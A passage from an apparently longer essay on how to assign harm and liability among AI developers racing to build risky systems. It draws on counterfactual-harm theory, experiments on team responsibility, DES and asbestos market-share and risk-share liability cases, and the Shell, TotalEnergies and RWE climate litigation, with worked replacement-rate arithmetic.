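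If A's system killed half of humanity when B's would otherwise have killed everyone, A would be in the manufacturer's position. If both systems would have killed everyone, A's harm would be strict, because the alternative was no worse.

Bob replies that the car could have warned him, and that he would then have steered round the obstacle. If he is right about his driving, including this third option means that the car strictly harmed him. The manufacturer had built the system to consider only two options. Similarly, developer A may describe its choice as entering the race or leaving it to B, but it might also have been able to enter and refuse to hurry, or to spend its money on making B's system safer.

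The default level of well-being is also a matter of judgement. Beckers and colleagues point out that a waiter who gets no tip can plausibly claim to have been harmed in the United States, where a tip is the norm, but not in much of Europe. If the default is a world without a catastrophe, A's system harms the people it kills. But A could make the replacement excuse again by arguing that those people were entitled to expect no better than what B would have done to them. If we accepted that default, the first condition would fail and A would have harmed nobody.

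*Counterfactual harm* (2022), by Richens, Beard and Thompson, objects that this definition counts too many acts as harmful, because one can choose which facts to hold fixed. In their view, causing a bad outcome is necessary for harm but not sufficient. They compare an act with a default action instead of a default level of well-being. Beckers and colleagues reply with the example of a doctor who follows the guidelines and gives a patient a drug that sets off a rare and severe allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, the doctor has done no harm, which seems wrong. Using a default action would especially favor AI developers if industry practice defined it, because a company that took the same risks as its competitors would never count as harming anyone.

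### How people judge members of a team

Psychologists have tested whether people assign responsibility in the way these formulas do. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) reports an experiment in which 40 people recruited online judged the players in a team game. To succeed, a player had to click on a moving dot enough times within a time limit. In some versions, the team won only if every player succeeded, and in others one success was enough. Participants rated how critical one player was to the team's result, and later how responsible that player was for the result in various situations.

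Participants held a player more responsible the closer the player came to deciding the result. In one set of games with the same structure, the average responsibility rating was 48 when two other players' results would have had to change to make the player decisive, and 58 when only one would. When the player was already decisive, the ratings were 82 and 90. Chockler and Halpern's formula predicts roughly this pattern.

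But participants also cared about how important the player had seemed beforehand. In two situations where Chockler and Halpern's formula gives the player a degree of responsibility of 1/2, the average rating was 25 in the one where the player was less critical and 66 in the other. The formula alone correlated at 0.77 with the ratings, and a model that also included criticality reached 0.90. Lagnado and colleagues fitted the combined model's weights to the same ratings, so part of the improvement may come from that model's extra flexibility.

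People also didn't simply divide a fixed amount of blame among everyone who failed. An earlier study, *Finding fault* (Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2012), compared teammates who were complements, meaning that both had to succeed, with teammates who were substitutes, meaning that one success was enough. When the team lost, participants blamed a player more if a complement had succeeded than if a substitute had. Equal division can't explain this result, because the number of players who failed was the same in both cases.

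Avoiding an AI catastrophe is like a game in which every player must succeed, because one fatal system can be enough to cause a catastrophe. When several players fail in such a game, Chockler and Halpern's formula reduces each one's responsibility, because the others' failures would have lost the game anyway. Yet in one set of games where every player failed, participants held a player more responsible when the team had needed everyone to succeed than when one success would have been enough, which is the opposite of what the formula predicts. If people judge companies in the same way, a developer whose system had the same fatal flaw as its rival's could not count on the public to halve its responsibility. However, the participants played a clicking game with no victims and rated responsibility for a team's result, not moral blame, so applying their judgments to an AI catastrophe is a large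 step.

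## The DES and asbestos cases: liability by share of risk

Chockler and Halpern give each of ten marksmen a tenth of the blame for a death when only one had live bullets and nobody knows which. Courts have faced the same uncertainty about which company caused an injury, and have had to decide who would pay.

A person who sues over an injury must normally show that it would not have happened but for the defendant's wrongful act (the "but for" test). The civil standard of proof is the balance of probabilities, so the claimant has to show only that this is more likely than not. As Lord Phillips noted in the UK Supreme Court's *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), under this standard some defendants pay for damage they didn't cause and others escape paying for damage they did. These errors may roughly cancel out if they fall on both sides, but they don't when many companies create the same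 danger and nobody can trace an injury to one of them, because each company can then argue in case after case that someone else probably caused the injury.

### Pills that nobody could trace

DES was a synthetic form of oestrogen that American doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage. The Food and Drug Administration permitted this use in 1947 and banned it in 1971, after studies had linked the drug to cancer in the daughters of women who took it. By one set of estimates, between 1.5 and 3 million women had taken it while pregnant. All the manufacturers used the same formula, and pharmacists filled prescriptions with whichever brand they had in stock. The cancer took at least ten years to appear. By then few families could find out which company had made the mother's pills, so the daughters lost nearly every case until the Supreme Court of California decided *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*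 in 1980.

Judith Sindell's lawyers relied on *Summers v. Tice*, a 1948 case in which two hunters fired carelessly towards a third man and a pellet hit his eye. Nobody could tell whose gun the pellet came from, so the court made both hunters liable for the whole injury unless one could clear himself. But both hunters were in court, whereas Sindell's appeal involved only five of the roughly 200 companies that had made DES, so the company whose pills did the harm might not have been among them.

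The judges also declined to treat the manufacturers as a group. Companies act in concert if they share a plan, even a tacit one, to do something wrongful, or knowingly help each other to do it. The DES makers had only relied on each other's tests and copied each other's marketing, as companies in most industries do. In an earlier case about exploding blasting caps, a federal court had held that six manufacturers could be jointly responsible, partly because they had handed some of their safety work to a trade association. The Supreme Court of California thought this reasoning did not suit 200 companies whose testing and labelling the government closely regulated. A handful of AI developers that set their safety standards through a common body would be more like the blasting-cap makers than the DES makers.

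The court instead adopted market-share liability, by four votes to three. If the claimant sues companies that together made a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken, each company pays a share of the damages equal to its share of that market. A company is not liable if it proves that it could not have made the pills her mother took. One of the original defendants had already left the case by showing that it did not make DES until after Sindell was born.

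Suppose DES injures 1,000 daughters and one company sold 20% of the pills, so its pills injured about 200 of them. The company would pay nobody under the ordinary test, because there is only a 20% chance that it made any particular mother's pills. Market-share liability would make it pay 20% of the damages in every case, which would cost it about as much as fully compensating the 200 daughters its pills injured. Justice Richardson objected in dissent that a company would have to pay even when it very probably had nothing to do with the injury. In this example, the company would pay in about 800 cases where another company made the pills. The majority's defence of the rule relies on the company's total payments across many cases, and would be much weaker if there were only one case.

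### Paying for another company's pills

The New York Court of Appeals went further in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co* (1989). It held that a company that had sold DES for use in pregnancy had to pay its share of the damages even if it could prove that the mother had taken another company's pills.

New York's judges used national sales from the start, partly for practical reasons. Nearly 500 similar cases were pending in the state, and California's courts had spent years trying to measure local markets before settling on a national one. But a company's share of national sales might differ greatly from its share of the injuries in New York, so the judges could not argue, as the Californian majority had, that each company would end up paying for roughly the harm it did. They divided the damages by the risk that each company had created for the public at large, which made evidence about one mother's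 pills irrelevant. A company might have such evidence only because its pills were easy to recognise or because it sold to certain pharmacies, and neither fact made its conduct better.

Judge Mollen, dissenting on this point, observed that no other court with a collective rule for DES had refused to let a company clear itself. Mollen would have released the companies that could do so and made the rest jointly and severally liable, so a victim could collect all of her damages from any one of them. The majority replied that a large manufacturer could then escape liability because its pill had a memorable shape, while a small one might have to pay all of the damages.

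New York's rule comes close to making companies pay for imposing a risk, but a daughter who stays healthy receives nothing. The injuries determine the total damages, and the risk each company created determines only its share. The judges also didn't ask how much risk would have remained if one company had stayed out of the market. Probably nearly all of it would have, because pharmacists would have filled the prescriptions with another brand. For the same reason, a literal but-for test could excuse even a company whose pills the mother certainly took. Yet the New York Court of Appeals took it for granted that ordinary product liability covers such a company, and the arms exporter's excuse that somebody else would have supplied the same thing played no part in its decision.

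Other states divided damages differently. In Wisconsin, the jury or judge decides how much risk each company created for the particular plaintiff, and market share is only one piece of evidence. In Washington, companies that can't clear themselves start with equal shares, and a company that proves it had a smaller share of the market pays less. If four companies start at 25% each and one proves its share was 10%, the other three rise to 30% each. Washington's rule gives companies a reason to disclose their records, which would be useful in an industry that keeps many of its figures secret.

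### The employer with 20% of the exposure

Asbestos causes nearly all cases of mesothelioma, a fatal cancer that often appears decades after the victim inhaled the fibres. Many British victims had worked for several employers that had each wrongly exposed them to asbestos. Inhaling more asbestos raises the risk of the disease, but no doctor could tell which employer's fibres had started it. The but-for test therefore left these workers with no claim against anyone.

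In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, made an exception to the ordinary test of causation and held that an employer that had materially increased a worker's risk of mesothelioma was liable even though nobody could prove it had caused the disease. Lord Bingham accepted that an employer might pay for harm it hadn't done, but thought leaving the victims with nothing would be more unjust. He added that an employer could avoid liability under the ordinary test by hiring only workers whom others had already overexposed to asbestos. An AI developer could avoid liability in the same way by entering a field where its rivals were already dangerous.

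The judges in *Fairchild* didn't settle how much each employer had to pay, and the UK House of Lords took up that question in *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006). Mr Barker had worked with asbestos for six weeks at one company, for about six months at another, which later became Corus, and for at least three short periods while self-employed. The first company was insolvent, and Corus objected to covering its part. Most of the judges agreed with Corus. They held that the damage an employer does in such a case is the creation of a risk, which can be divided even though the disease cannot. Lord Hoffmann compared the employers to raffle entrants, since someone who buys a whole book of tickets is more likely to win than someone who buys one. Corus therefore owed only its share. But a worker still had to develop the disease before suing, because English law gives no damages for a risk of this kind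 that never materialises.

This reduced what families could recover when their relatives' employers had gone out of business. In a case that the judges heard alongside Barker's, a Mr Patterson had spent 83% of his time working with asbestos at companies that were now insolvent, so his family could hope to recover only about 17% of their loss. Parliament changed the rule for mesothelioma later that year. Section 3 of the Compensation Act 2006 makes every employer that is liable for a case of mesothelioma jointly and severally liable for all the damage. The section does not apply to other diseases.

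To compare the rules, suppose a worker's family is entitled to £100,000. Employer X was responsible for 20% of the exposure, Y for 35%, and Z, which is now insolvent, for 45%.

| Rule | Family can claim from X | X's final cost | Family receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| *Fairchild*, as the lower courts applied it | £100,000 | £36,364 | £100,000 |
| *Barker* | £20,000 | £20,000 | £55,000 |
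| Section 3 | £100,000 | £36,364 | £100,000 |

The figure of £36,364 is based on X and Y dividing the damages in proportion to exposure, so that X pays 20/55. If Y were insolvent too, X would pay the full £100,000. American market-share liability would give the same figures as *Barker* if X's market share were 20%, because California and New York both limit each company to its own share. If X could prove that its product had not caused the injury, it would pay nothing in California but still £20,000 in New York.

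Section 3 can impose heavy liability on an employer that added only a little to the risk. Enid Costello breathed small amounts of asbestos while working at a factory in Cheshire between 1966 and 1984, and died of mesothelioma in 2006. The asbestos in outdoor air had already given her a risk of 24 in a million. The trial judge found that the factory had raised it to 28.39 in a million, an increase of 18%. Her employer, Greif, argued that it should be liable only if it had more than doubled her risk.

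Greif's argument comes from epidemiology. If the factory simply added some cases to those that ordinary air would have caused,

chance that the factory made the difference = (28.39 − 24) ÷ 28.39 ≈ 15.5%.

This is the attributable fraction, and it exceeds 50% only if the exposure more than doubles the risk. Greif was therefore asking the court to apply a statistical form of the but-for test. The UK Supreme Court dismissed its appeal, and Greif was liable for the whole loss. The 15.5% may understate the factory's part in the illness, because fibres from the factory and from the air could have acted together. A cell is thought to need six or seven mutations before it becomes malignant, and asbestos may contribute to each.

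Lord Phillips asked why, if judges could measure each employer's share of the risk well enough to divide damages under *Barker*, they couldn't use the same figures to apply the ordinary test. Under that test, an employer with 60% of the exposure would pay full damages and one with 20% would pay nothing. But over 100 such deaths, the 60% employer would pay for all 100 after causing about 60, and the 20% employer would pay for none after causing about 20. Dividing damages by share of risk would bring what each employer pays much closer to the harm it causes.

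In a later case, the UK Supreme Court described the special rule for mesothelioma as operating within a "Fairchild enclave". English judges would have to extend the rule to cover AI developers. They have refused to apply it where the possible causes work in different ways, as when a premature baby went blind and excess oxygen was only one of five possible causes. The rule might cover two similar AI models that could each have given an attacker the same help, but it would be much harder to apply to an epidemic that might have come from an attacker with an AI model or from nature.

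### Whether the other hunter should pay

New York's refusal to let companies clear themselves raises the question of why it should matter who caused a harm. In "Remarks on Causation and Liability" (1984), the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson considers the two hunters, Tice and Simonson, and imagines that new evidence proves the pellet came from Tice's gun. She thinks Tice alone should then pay, although Simonson was just as careless.

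Fischer and Ennis, in *Causation and Liability*, divide Thomson's argument into two steps. In the first, A freely and knowingly injures himself. A can't demand compensation from B, however badly B was behaving at the time, because B's freedom of action protects B. In the second, something else injures A, but B again has no part in it. Everything true of B could also have been true if A had injured himself, so nothing about B gives A a claim on B's money.

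Fischer and Ennis doubt both steps. If A and B take turns playing Russian roulette on A's foot and the gun happens to fire on A's turn, it isn't obvious that B owes nothing. Even if B owes nothing, the reason may be that nobody has to compensate people for injuries they chose to inflict on themselves, which wouldn't apply if C shot A. An appeal to freedom doesn't settle the matter either. Thomson's argument depends on people being free to do anything that injures nobody, but they might be free to do only what imposes no significant risk on anybody.

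Fischer and Ennis suggest, but don't claim to prove, that Simonson should pay as much as Tice because only luck separates them. This is closer to New York's rule than to California's, although New York divides liability by risk rather than equally. The argument from luck may go too far. Whether a careless shot hits anyone is also a matter of luck, so a hunter whose pellets land in an empty field might owe something too. Fischer and Ennis don't think it's obviously wrong that a person could owe compensation just for imposing a serious risk, but their view doesn't require it.

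Fischer and Ennis do set a limit on liability. If Simonson had stayed at home with a cold, he would owe nothing, even if he would have been just as careless on the hunt. Similarly, a company that would have built a dangerous system if a rival had declined a licence doesn't owe compensation for what the rival built. Fischer and Ennis also concede that their approach is impractical for most accidents, because carelessness that hurts nobody seldom leaves a trace. This is less of a problem for the most capable AI systems, since only a few companies build them and their names are public.

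*Partial Liability* (Kaiserman, 2017) still bases liability on causation, but argues that defendants should be liable for a loss only to the degree that their wrongdoing contributed to causing it. In one example, drunkenness and a rainstorm both contribute to an outcome, and the relevant probabilities are 0.9 for the drunkenness and 0.2 for the rainstorm. Dividing each probability by their sum of 1.1 gives the paper's corrected figures, a contribution of about 0.82 from the drunkenness and 0.18 from the rainstorm.

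This theory would leave some victims only partly compensated. If a car crash were attributed 82% to a drunk driver and the rest to rain, the driver would pay for 82% of the loss and the victim would bear the remainder. The theory also requires causation to come in degrees, which Baron, Beebee and colleagues dispute.

Kaiserman's principle doesn't clearly support *Barker*, either. If a single fibre started the disease, employer X contributed either everything or nothing, and the 20% describes only our uncertainty about which. The same is true when Developers A and B race and only one system can do the harm. After an untraceable catastrophe, there is a 5/17 (about 29%) chance that A's system caused it, but that doesn't mean A's system did 29% of the damage. Degrees of contribution matter if the two systems are dangerous only together, because both then contribute to the same catastrophe.

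### Choosing a unit for AI

Suppose an AI system causes a catastrophe that courts and companies survive, and nobody can tell whose system it was. For example, an attacker might have used models from both A and B and then destroyed the records. A court that wanted to divide the loss would need a substitute for market share.

American courts require products to be fungible, or interchangeable, before applying market-share liability, so they have applied it to very few. *Beyond Market Share Liability* (Rostron, 2004) proposes a form of proportional liability for products that aren't fungible. The courts' requirement is still useful, because market share is a better guide to risk when products are alike. All DES pills had the same formula, so a company's share of sales was a good guide to its share of the danger. Share of users would be a less reliable guide for AI, because two systems with the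 same number of users can differ greatly in how likely they are to cause a disaster.

The number of users is the nearest equivalent to sales, and might work for harms from everyday use. But a system could cause a catastrophe inside the company that built it, before it had any users. A measure based on computing power would include such a system, although a company can use computing power to make a system safer as well as more powerful. Capability matters because a weak system may be unable to do much damage, but a capable system may be well controlled. The probability of failure is the most direct measure of the danger, but nobody can observe it.

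The choice can greatly change the result. Suppose A has 75% of the users and 60% of the computing power, and that each developer's chance of coming first in the race is a rough measure of its capability.

| Unit | A's share | A's part of total risk, in points | B's part, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 75% | 12.75 | 4.25 |
| Computing power | 60% | 10.2 | 6.8 |
| Capability | 50% | 8.5 | 8.5 |
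| Failure rate when first | 29% | 5 | 12 |

B's system is more than twice as likely to fail when it comes first, but A would pay three times as much as B if the court counted users. Counting users would also weaken B's incentive to improve. If B cut its failure rate from 24% to 12%, total risk would fall by 6 points, but B's own part would fall by only a quarter of that, or 1.5 points, while A's part would fall by 4.5.

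Dividing in proportion to failure rates avoids this problem, but A's part is then 5 points, the same as its proximate-cause probability. (If the developers were not equally likely to come first, the court would have to weight each failure rate by that developer's chance of coming first.) So the better the unit tracks danger in this race, the less the proportional share adds to what we already know from the proximate-cause probability. A court would need a substitute such as users or computing power only if it couldn't estimate the failure rates.

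As a compromise, the judges in *Barker* suggested that a court in an asbestos case could start with the length of each exposure, which is fairly easy to establish, and then adjust for its intensity and the type of asbestos. In an AI case, a court could start with computing power and adjust for evidence about safety, such as test results and past incidents. To make developers produce that evidence, the court could adapt Washington's presumption of equal shares and let a company pay less only if it proved that its system was safer.

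Better evidence would not solve every problem. Employers' contributions to the risk of mesothelioma can be added together because the risk rises in proportion to the amount of asbestos inhaled, but AI developers affect each other's risks. The 2 points that A adds by making B hurry would be counted in B's share, and A would get no credit for the 10 points it removes by sometimes beating B. If the systems are dangerous only together, each one's chance of causing a catastrophe alone is zero, so dividing liability in proportion to those chances would mean dividing zero by zero.

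California's main justification for market-share liability also fails if there is only one catastrophe. A DES manufacturer that paid too much in one case paid too little in another, but a developer that pays for a single disaster it didn't cause has no other case to offset the overpayment. New York's justification still works because it depends on the risk each company created, not on matching payments to injuries.

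Joint and several liability would let victims collect without waiting for a court to choose a unit, but the companies would still need one to divide the damages among themselves. If B couldn't pay, A would have to cover the whole loss, however small A's share of the risk. A developer that expected this rule would have a reason to find out how safe and how solvent its rivals were before joining them.

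## Shell, RWE and the claim that others will supply the market

A developer that expects a rival to take its place is predicting how a market will behave, and may be wrong. Oil, gas and coal suppliers have relied on the same prediction in court. In the Dutch case against Shell, appeal judges asked how much one company's cut would change global emissions. In a German case against the energy company RWE, judges accepted in principle that a company could owe part of a cost, in proportion to its share of past emissions.

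### The order against Shell

Companies sort their greenhouse gas emissions into three "scopes". Scope 1 covers emissions from sources the company owns or controls, and Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity it buys. Scope 3 covers other indirect emissions, including those from customers burning the fuel it sells. For an oil company, Scope 3 is by far the largest.

The environmental group Milieudefensie and six other organisations sued Shell in 2018. According to the case note *Milieudefensie et al v Royal Dutch Shell plc*, Shell's emissions since 1890 account for 1.8% of the global total. The Hague District Court (2021) ordered Shell to cut its group's emissions, including Scope 3 emissions, by a net 45% from 2019 levels by 2030, but left it free to choose how. Shell had argued that if it sold less fuel, another supplier would sell that fuel instead. The court replied that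 any reduction in greenhouse gases helps to limit climate change, and it assumed that limiting production would reduce them.

On 12 November 2024, the Hague Court of Appeal (2024) overturned the order and dismissed all the claims. The claim on Scopes 1 and 2 failed because Shell already planned a cut of about 48% from 2019 levels, more than the 45% the claimants wanted, and the judges saw no sufficient reason to think it would miss that target. The Scope 3 claim failed because the judges could not find a percentage that applied to Shell. The 45% was a global average across all sectors, and estimates for oil alone ranged from 28.5% to 51.7% even after the claimants had recalculated them. The judges then gave replacement as an additional reason to reject the Scope 3 order. The law firm Loyens & Loeff calls this argument central to the judges' reasoning, but the claim would have failed without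 it.

The appeal judges held that Shell still had a duty of care. They said companies must help limit dangerous climate change by reducing their emissions, whatever other legislation requires of them, and that this duty may extend to Scope 3. They expected more of Shell than of most companies because it has been a major seller of fossil fuels for over a century. They also thought its planned investments in new oil and gas fields might conflict with the duty, but left that question open because the claimants had asked for a cut in emissions, not a ban on new fields.

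One of the judges' objections to a fixed percentage also applies to AI. If Shell sells gas to a factory that used to burn another supplier's coal, Shell's Scope 3 emissions rise, but the world's emissions may fall. Similarly, Developer A's entry gives it a share of the risk but lowers the total.

### Selling less without producing less

Under Dutch law, claimants need a sufficient interest in the order they seek. Judges test this by comparing the situation with the order to the situation without it, which amounts to calculating the order's counterfactual difference.

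Shell told the appeal judges that only about a third of its Scope 3 emissions came from oil and gas it had produced itself. The rest came from fuel it bought from other producers and resold. Shell could therefore have met the 45% target by reselling less, without cutting its own production. The other producers would have found another reseller, and customers would have burned the same fuel.

Shell's economist, Richard Druce, supported this with the example of Enron, a large energy trader that went bankrupt in 2001. He found that the bankruptcy affected the spot market for oil for only a few months, which suggested that other traders had quickly taken over Enron's business. The claimants answered that Shell's trading arm would be much harder to replace, because it owns tankers and storage terminals and lends money to independent producers. They added that Shell earned about $86 a barrel and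 Enron only about $1. The judges rejected that comparison because the $86 also had to cover the cost of finding and producing oil. They also pointed out that the trading arm would not have to shrink, because whoever sold the fuel in Shell's place could hire its ships and tanks.

The claimants' experts, Erickson and Green, cited research on what would happen if the United States stopped issuing new licences to extract fossil fuels. World consumption would fall by 0.2 to 0.6 units for every unit of American production lost. The judges did not think this helped the claimants, because it concerned production across a vast region rather than sales by one company. They also thought it too speculative to assume that an order against Shell would make other companies more cautious about investing in oil.

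The appeal judges found that the claimants had not shown that emissions would fall if Shell resold less fuel. They did not find that other sellers would replace all of Shell's fuel, so a case with better evidence, or one seeking a different order, could end differently.

Milieudefensie took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which heard it in May 2026. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the court will examine only whether the appeal judges applied the law correctly and explained their factual findings adequately. The court could also refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice or send the case back to a court of appeal. Milieudefensie's *Shell tries to muddy the waters in Climate Case Supreme Court appeal* (2026) says that both sides filed their last submissions on 17 July, and that the group expected an advisory opinion by the end of 2026 and a ruling in the first half of 2027. Chambers'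 *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, says the ruling could come as late as the third quarter of 2027.

In April 2026, Milieudefensie began a second case, seeking further cuts in emissions between 2030 and 2050 and an end to drilling in new fields. Shell could not comply with a ban on drilling by giving up resale.

### How much of a withdrawal others replace

When a producer leaves a market, buyers compete for what remains and the price rises. The higher price leads other producers to supply more and some buyers to use less. The replacement rate is the fraction of the lost output that other producers make up.

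Suppose a company stops producing 100 barrels of oil a day. For every $1 that the price rises, other producers supply 30 more barrels and buyers use 20 fewer. The price rises until these two responses close the gap:

(30 + 20) × price rise = 100, so price rise = $2.

Other producers then supply 30 × 2 = 60 more barrels and buyers use 20 × 2 = 40 fewer, so the replacement rate is 60%. The company was selling 100 barrels a day but added only 40 to the world's consumption.

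In general,

replacement rate = s ÷ (s + d),

where s is the extra supply from other producers for each dollar on the price, and d is the fall in demand. The rate reaches 100% only if buyers ignore the price completely or other producers can supply as much as anyone wants at the old price. It is zero only if other producers cannot expand at all, or if buyers would give up the product at the slightest increase. Few markets are at either extreme. The rate can also change over time, since new wells take years to drill and people take years to replace their cars and boilers.

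The research that Erickson and Green cited implies a replacement rate of 40% to 80%, and this example uses the midpoint, 60%.

The formula does not include the company's size. If the company had withdrawn 10 barrels instead of 100, the price would have risen by only 20 cents, but other producers would still have replaced 60% of the loss. A tiny price rise affects very many buyers, and the small reductions in what they use add up, like the single beans that Glover's bandits took from each bowl. This weakens the appeal judges' contrast between the United States and a single company.

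The contrast still has some force, because a government that refuses to license a field keeps every company out of it, whereas if Shell alone declines to drill there, another company may do so. The judges' distinction between production and resale is stronger, because a reseller that withdraws takes no fuel off the market. The price then rises only if distribution becomes more expensive.

If we count Shell's Scope 3 emissions as 100 units, about 33 come from its own production. If Shell cut 45 units of resale and other traders took over all of it, its reported emissions would fall by 45 units, but global emissions would not fall. If it instead cut 30 units of production and 15 of resale, its reported emissions would still fall by 45 units. At a replacement rate of 60% for production, global emissions would fall by 12 units (30 × 0.4).

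The replacement may also be dirtier than the original. If each replacement barrel caused 1.25 times the emissions, the 60 extra barrels would do as much damage as 75 of the company's own, and its withdrawal would save the equivalent of only 25 barrels. If each caused twice the emissions, the withdrawal would make matters worse. To find the difference a supplier makes, we therefore have to multiply the replacement rate by the harm that each replacement unit does:

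difference per unit = harm from the supplier's unit − (replacement rate × harm from a replacement unit).

### Coal that someone else would have mined

In 2017, American judges rejected a federal agency's assumption that other mines would replace all the coal lost if it refused new leases. The Bureau of Land Management, which leases federal land to mining companies, had approved four coal leases in Wyoming's Powder River Basin. The mines involved produced 230 million tons a year, about 20% of the country's coal, according to Legal Planet's *News Flash* (2017). In the environmental study that federal law required before approval, the agency concluded that refusing the leases would not reduce national carbon dioxide emissions, because other mines would supply the same amount of coal.

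Two environmental groups challenged this conclusion, and the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in their favour in *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management* (Briscoe, 2017). The agency had no evidence that other mines could meet the demand without a rise in price, and one of its own main sources contradicted this assumption (Quimbee, *WildEarth Guardians v. U.S. Bureau of Land Management*). Coal from the Powder River Basin is generally cheaper than other coal, so power stations would have paid more for a replacement and would probably have burned less coal. E&E News' *Feds on notice as court smacks down climate review for coal* quotes the judges as calling the assumption "irrational" and contrary to basic principles of supply and demand. The judges would have rejected it even if the agency had collected enough data to compare its options.

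The Bureau of Land Management's *Wright Area Coal Leasing 10th Circuit Court Remand Environmental Assessment* (2018) records that the judges left the leases in place and that a lower court ordered the agency to revise its analysis. The judges did not stop the mining or estimate the true replacement rate.

In both cases, the side that had to supply evidence about replacement lost. The claimants in The Hague had to show that cutting Shell's sales would do some good, and the American agency had to justify its claim that refusing the leases would make no difference. Putting the burden on the party that claims replacement, as the American case did, seems better suited to AI, because a developer that cites its rivals knows more about the market than the public does. A developer that proved its rivals would replace it would still have to show that replacement excuses anything, which the arms seller's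 critics deny.

### Counting a company's contribution

French judges recently imposed a duty on the oil company TotalEnergies without estimating how much of its supply other producers would replace. French law requires large companies to publish a "vigilance plan" that identifies the serious risks their activities pose to people and the environment and sets out measures to prevent them. TotalEnergies had left its Scope 3 emissions out of its plan. It estimated those emissions at 342 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, ten times the 34 million tonnes from Scopes 1 and 2.

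TotalEnergies argued that including its customers' emissions would not reduce greenhouse gases in the atmosphere. According to SpaceDaily, one of its lawyers told the court that the company accounted for less than 2% of global production, so global warming would continue even if it shut down. On 25 June 2026, the Paris Judicial Court (2026) nevertheless gave the company six months to add Scope 3 emissions to its plan, along with measures to address them. The judges reasoned that anyone who extracts and sells a barrel of oil can be sure someone will burn it, and that the law covers risks a company contributes to. They refused to set a target for reducing emissions, because the law leaves the choice of measures to the company.

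Rocha (2026), in *From Causation to Contribution*, interprets the decision as a new kind of environmental accountability based on contribution. Milieudefensie goes further and cites the decision as a rejection of the argument that an obligation on one company would be ineffective. That reads too much into the decision, since the judges did not work out what other suppliers would do if TotalEnergies produced less. They did not need to, because a company can identify the risks from its own products even if a rival would have sold identical ones. A similar law for AI could require Developer A to report the 5% chance that its own system causes a catastrophe, and A could not leave it out by citing B's 20%.

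### A Peruvian farmer's claim against RWE

Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide from Huaraz in Peru, owns a house that could flood if water bursts out of Lake Palcacocha, a glacial lake above the town. In 2015, he sued RWE, which has run coal mines and power plants for decades. According to Noerr's *Lliuya v RWE* (2025), he wanted the court to declare that RWE must pay a proportionate share of the cost of protecting his property. He did not ask RWE to cut its emissions.

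His lawyers calculated the share by dividing RWE's historic emissions by all the greenhouse gases that people have emitted since the start of the industrial era:

RWE's emissions ÷ global emissions = 0.47%.

GlobalCapital's *Climate litigation risk rises after German verdict on RWE* reports that Lliuya sought €17,000, and that global emissions were counted from 1750. RWE's share was first estimated at 0.47%, so the whole cost of the flood defences must have been about €17,000 ÷ 0.0047 = €3.6 million. By the time of the judgment, the estimate had fallen to 0.38%, which would reduce RWE's part of that cost to about €13,700. CMS's *Hamm Higher Regional Court dismisses Lliuya v RWE climate action* notes that Lliuya's lawyer declared the remaining 0.09 percentage points of the claim settled.

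A regional court in Essen dismissed the case in 2016. According to the law firm Ashurst, the judges thought that the risk of flooding would remain without RWE's emissions, and that even a major emitter contributes too little to make the consequences of climate change significantly worse.

The Essen judges' argument resembles Shell's but rests on a different assumption. Shell claimed that other companies would replace the fuel it stopped selling. The judges assumed that nobody would replace RWE's emissions, and still found the remaining emissions sufficient for the danger. A study of the energy market could therefore test Shell's claim but not the judges' reasoning. However, removing 0.38% of emissions might reduce the danger slightly even if it did not eliminate it. The judges also compared a small cause with an enormous problem, which is the illusion of scale that Glover described, although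 Lliuya was asking RWE for only a correspondingly small part of the cost.

The Higher Regional Court in Hamm disagreed with the Essen court about the law and heard evidence. Its judges inspected the house and the lake. On 28 May 2025, they dismissed Lliuya's claim because the danger to his house was too small, not because RWE's share of emissions was. The experts had put the chance of a flood or mudslide reaching the house within thirty years very low.

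The Hamm judges sided with him on liability in principle, relying on section 1004 of the German Civil Code, which protects owners against interference with their property. AFP's *German court sets climate precedent but rejects Peruvian farmer's claim* (2025) reports that they concluded a company may have to take preventive measures against the effects of its emissions. If it definitively refuses, a court could rule, even before anyone has spent money on protection, that the company must pay in proportion to its share of emissions. Morgan Lewis' *A German Court Goes Green* (2025) adds that even a small contribution from lawful emissions could be enough if it was not negligible. Lexxion's *C2LI Litigation Brief #2/2025* (2025) notes that the judges also saw nothing improper in asking one company to pay a tiny part of the cost.

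These statements do not bind other courts, because the judges did not need them to dismiss the claim. In May 2026, Germany's highest civil court also declined to require BMW and Mercedes-Benz to reduce emissions. According to Chambers, the judges did not accept that they had a role in such matters. But those cases were about reducing emissions, whereas Lliuya wanted RWE to help pay for protection against the effects of climate change.

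RWE's 0.38% is a proportional share, much like a drug company's share of the DES market. It does not measure how much RWE changed the climate. If RWE had never existed, other companies would probably have supplied some of the same electricity, partly by burning coal. If replacing RWE's electricity had produced 60% as many emissions as RWE did, RWE would have added about 0.15% to the global total, but its proportional share would still be 0.38%.

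Unlike market-share liability for DES, the Hamm approach would let a homeowner in real danger make a polluter help pay for protection before any harm occurred. A court applying this approach to AI could charge each developer a share of the cost of precautions, but would still need a unit for dividing that cost.

### Replacement rates for AI

We can apply the same arithmetic to the case of the single licence, in which A's system has an 8% chance of causing a catastrophe and B's has a 20% chance. So far we have assumed that B is certain to take the licence if A declines it. Suppose instead that B takes it with probability r, and that otherwise nobody builds anything. Then

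difference for A = 8% − (r × 20%).

| Chance that a rival replaces A | A's difference if the rival is as safe as A | A's difference if the rival is B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +8 | +8 |
| 40% | +4.8 | 0 |
| 60% | +3.2 | −4 |
| 80% | +1.6 | −8 |
| 100% | 0 | −12 |

The differences are in percentage points. A's proximate-cause probability is 8% in every row. A lowers total risk only if the chance that B would replace it is above 8 ÷ 20 = 40%. If B's system had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe instead of 20%, that threshold would rise to 80%. A developer that is only slightly safer than its rival therefore needs much stronger evidence that the rival would take its place.

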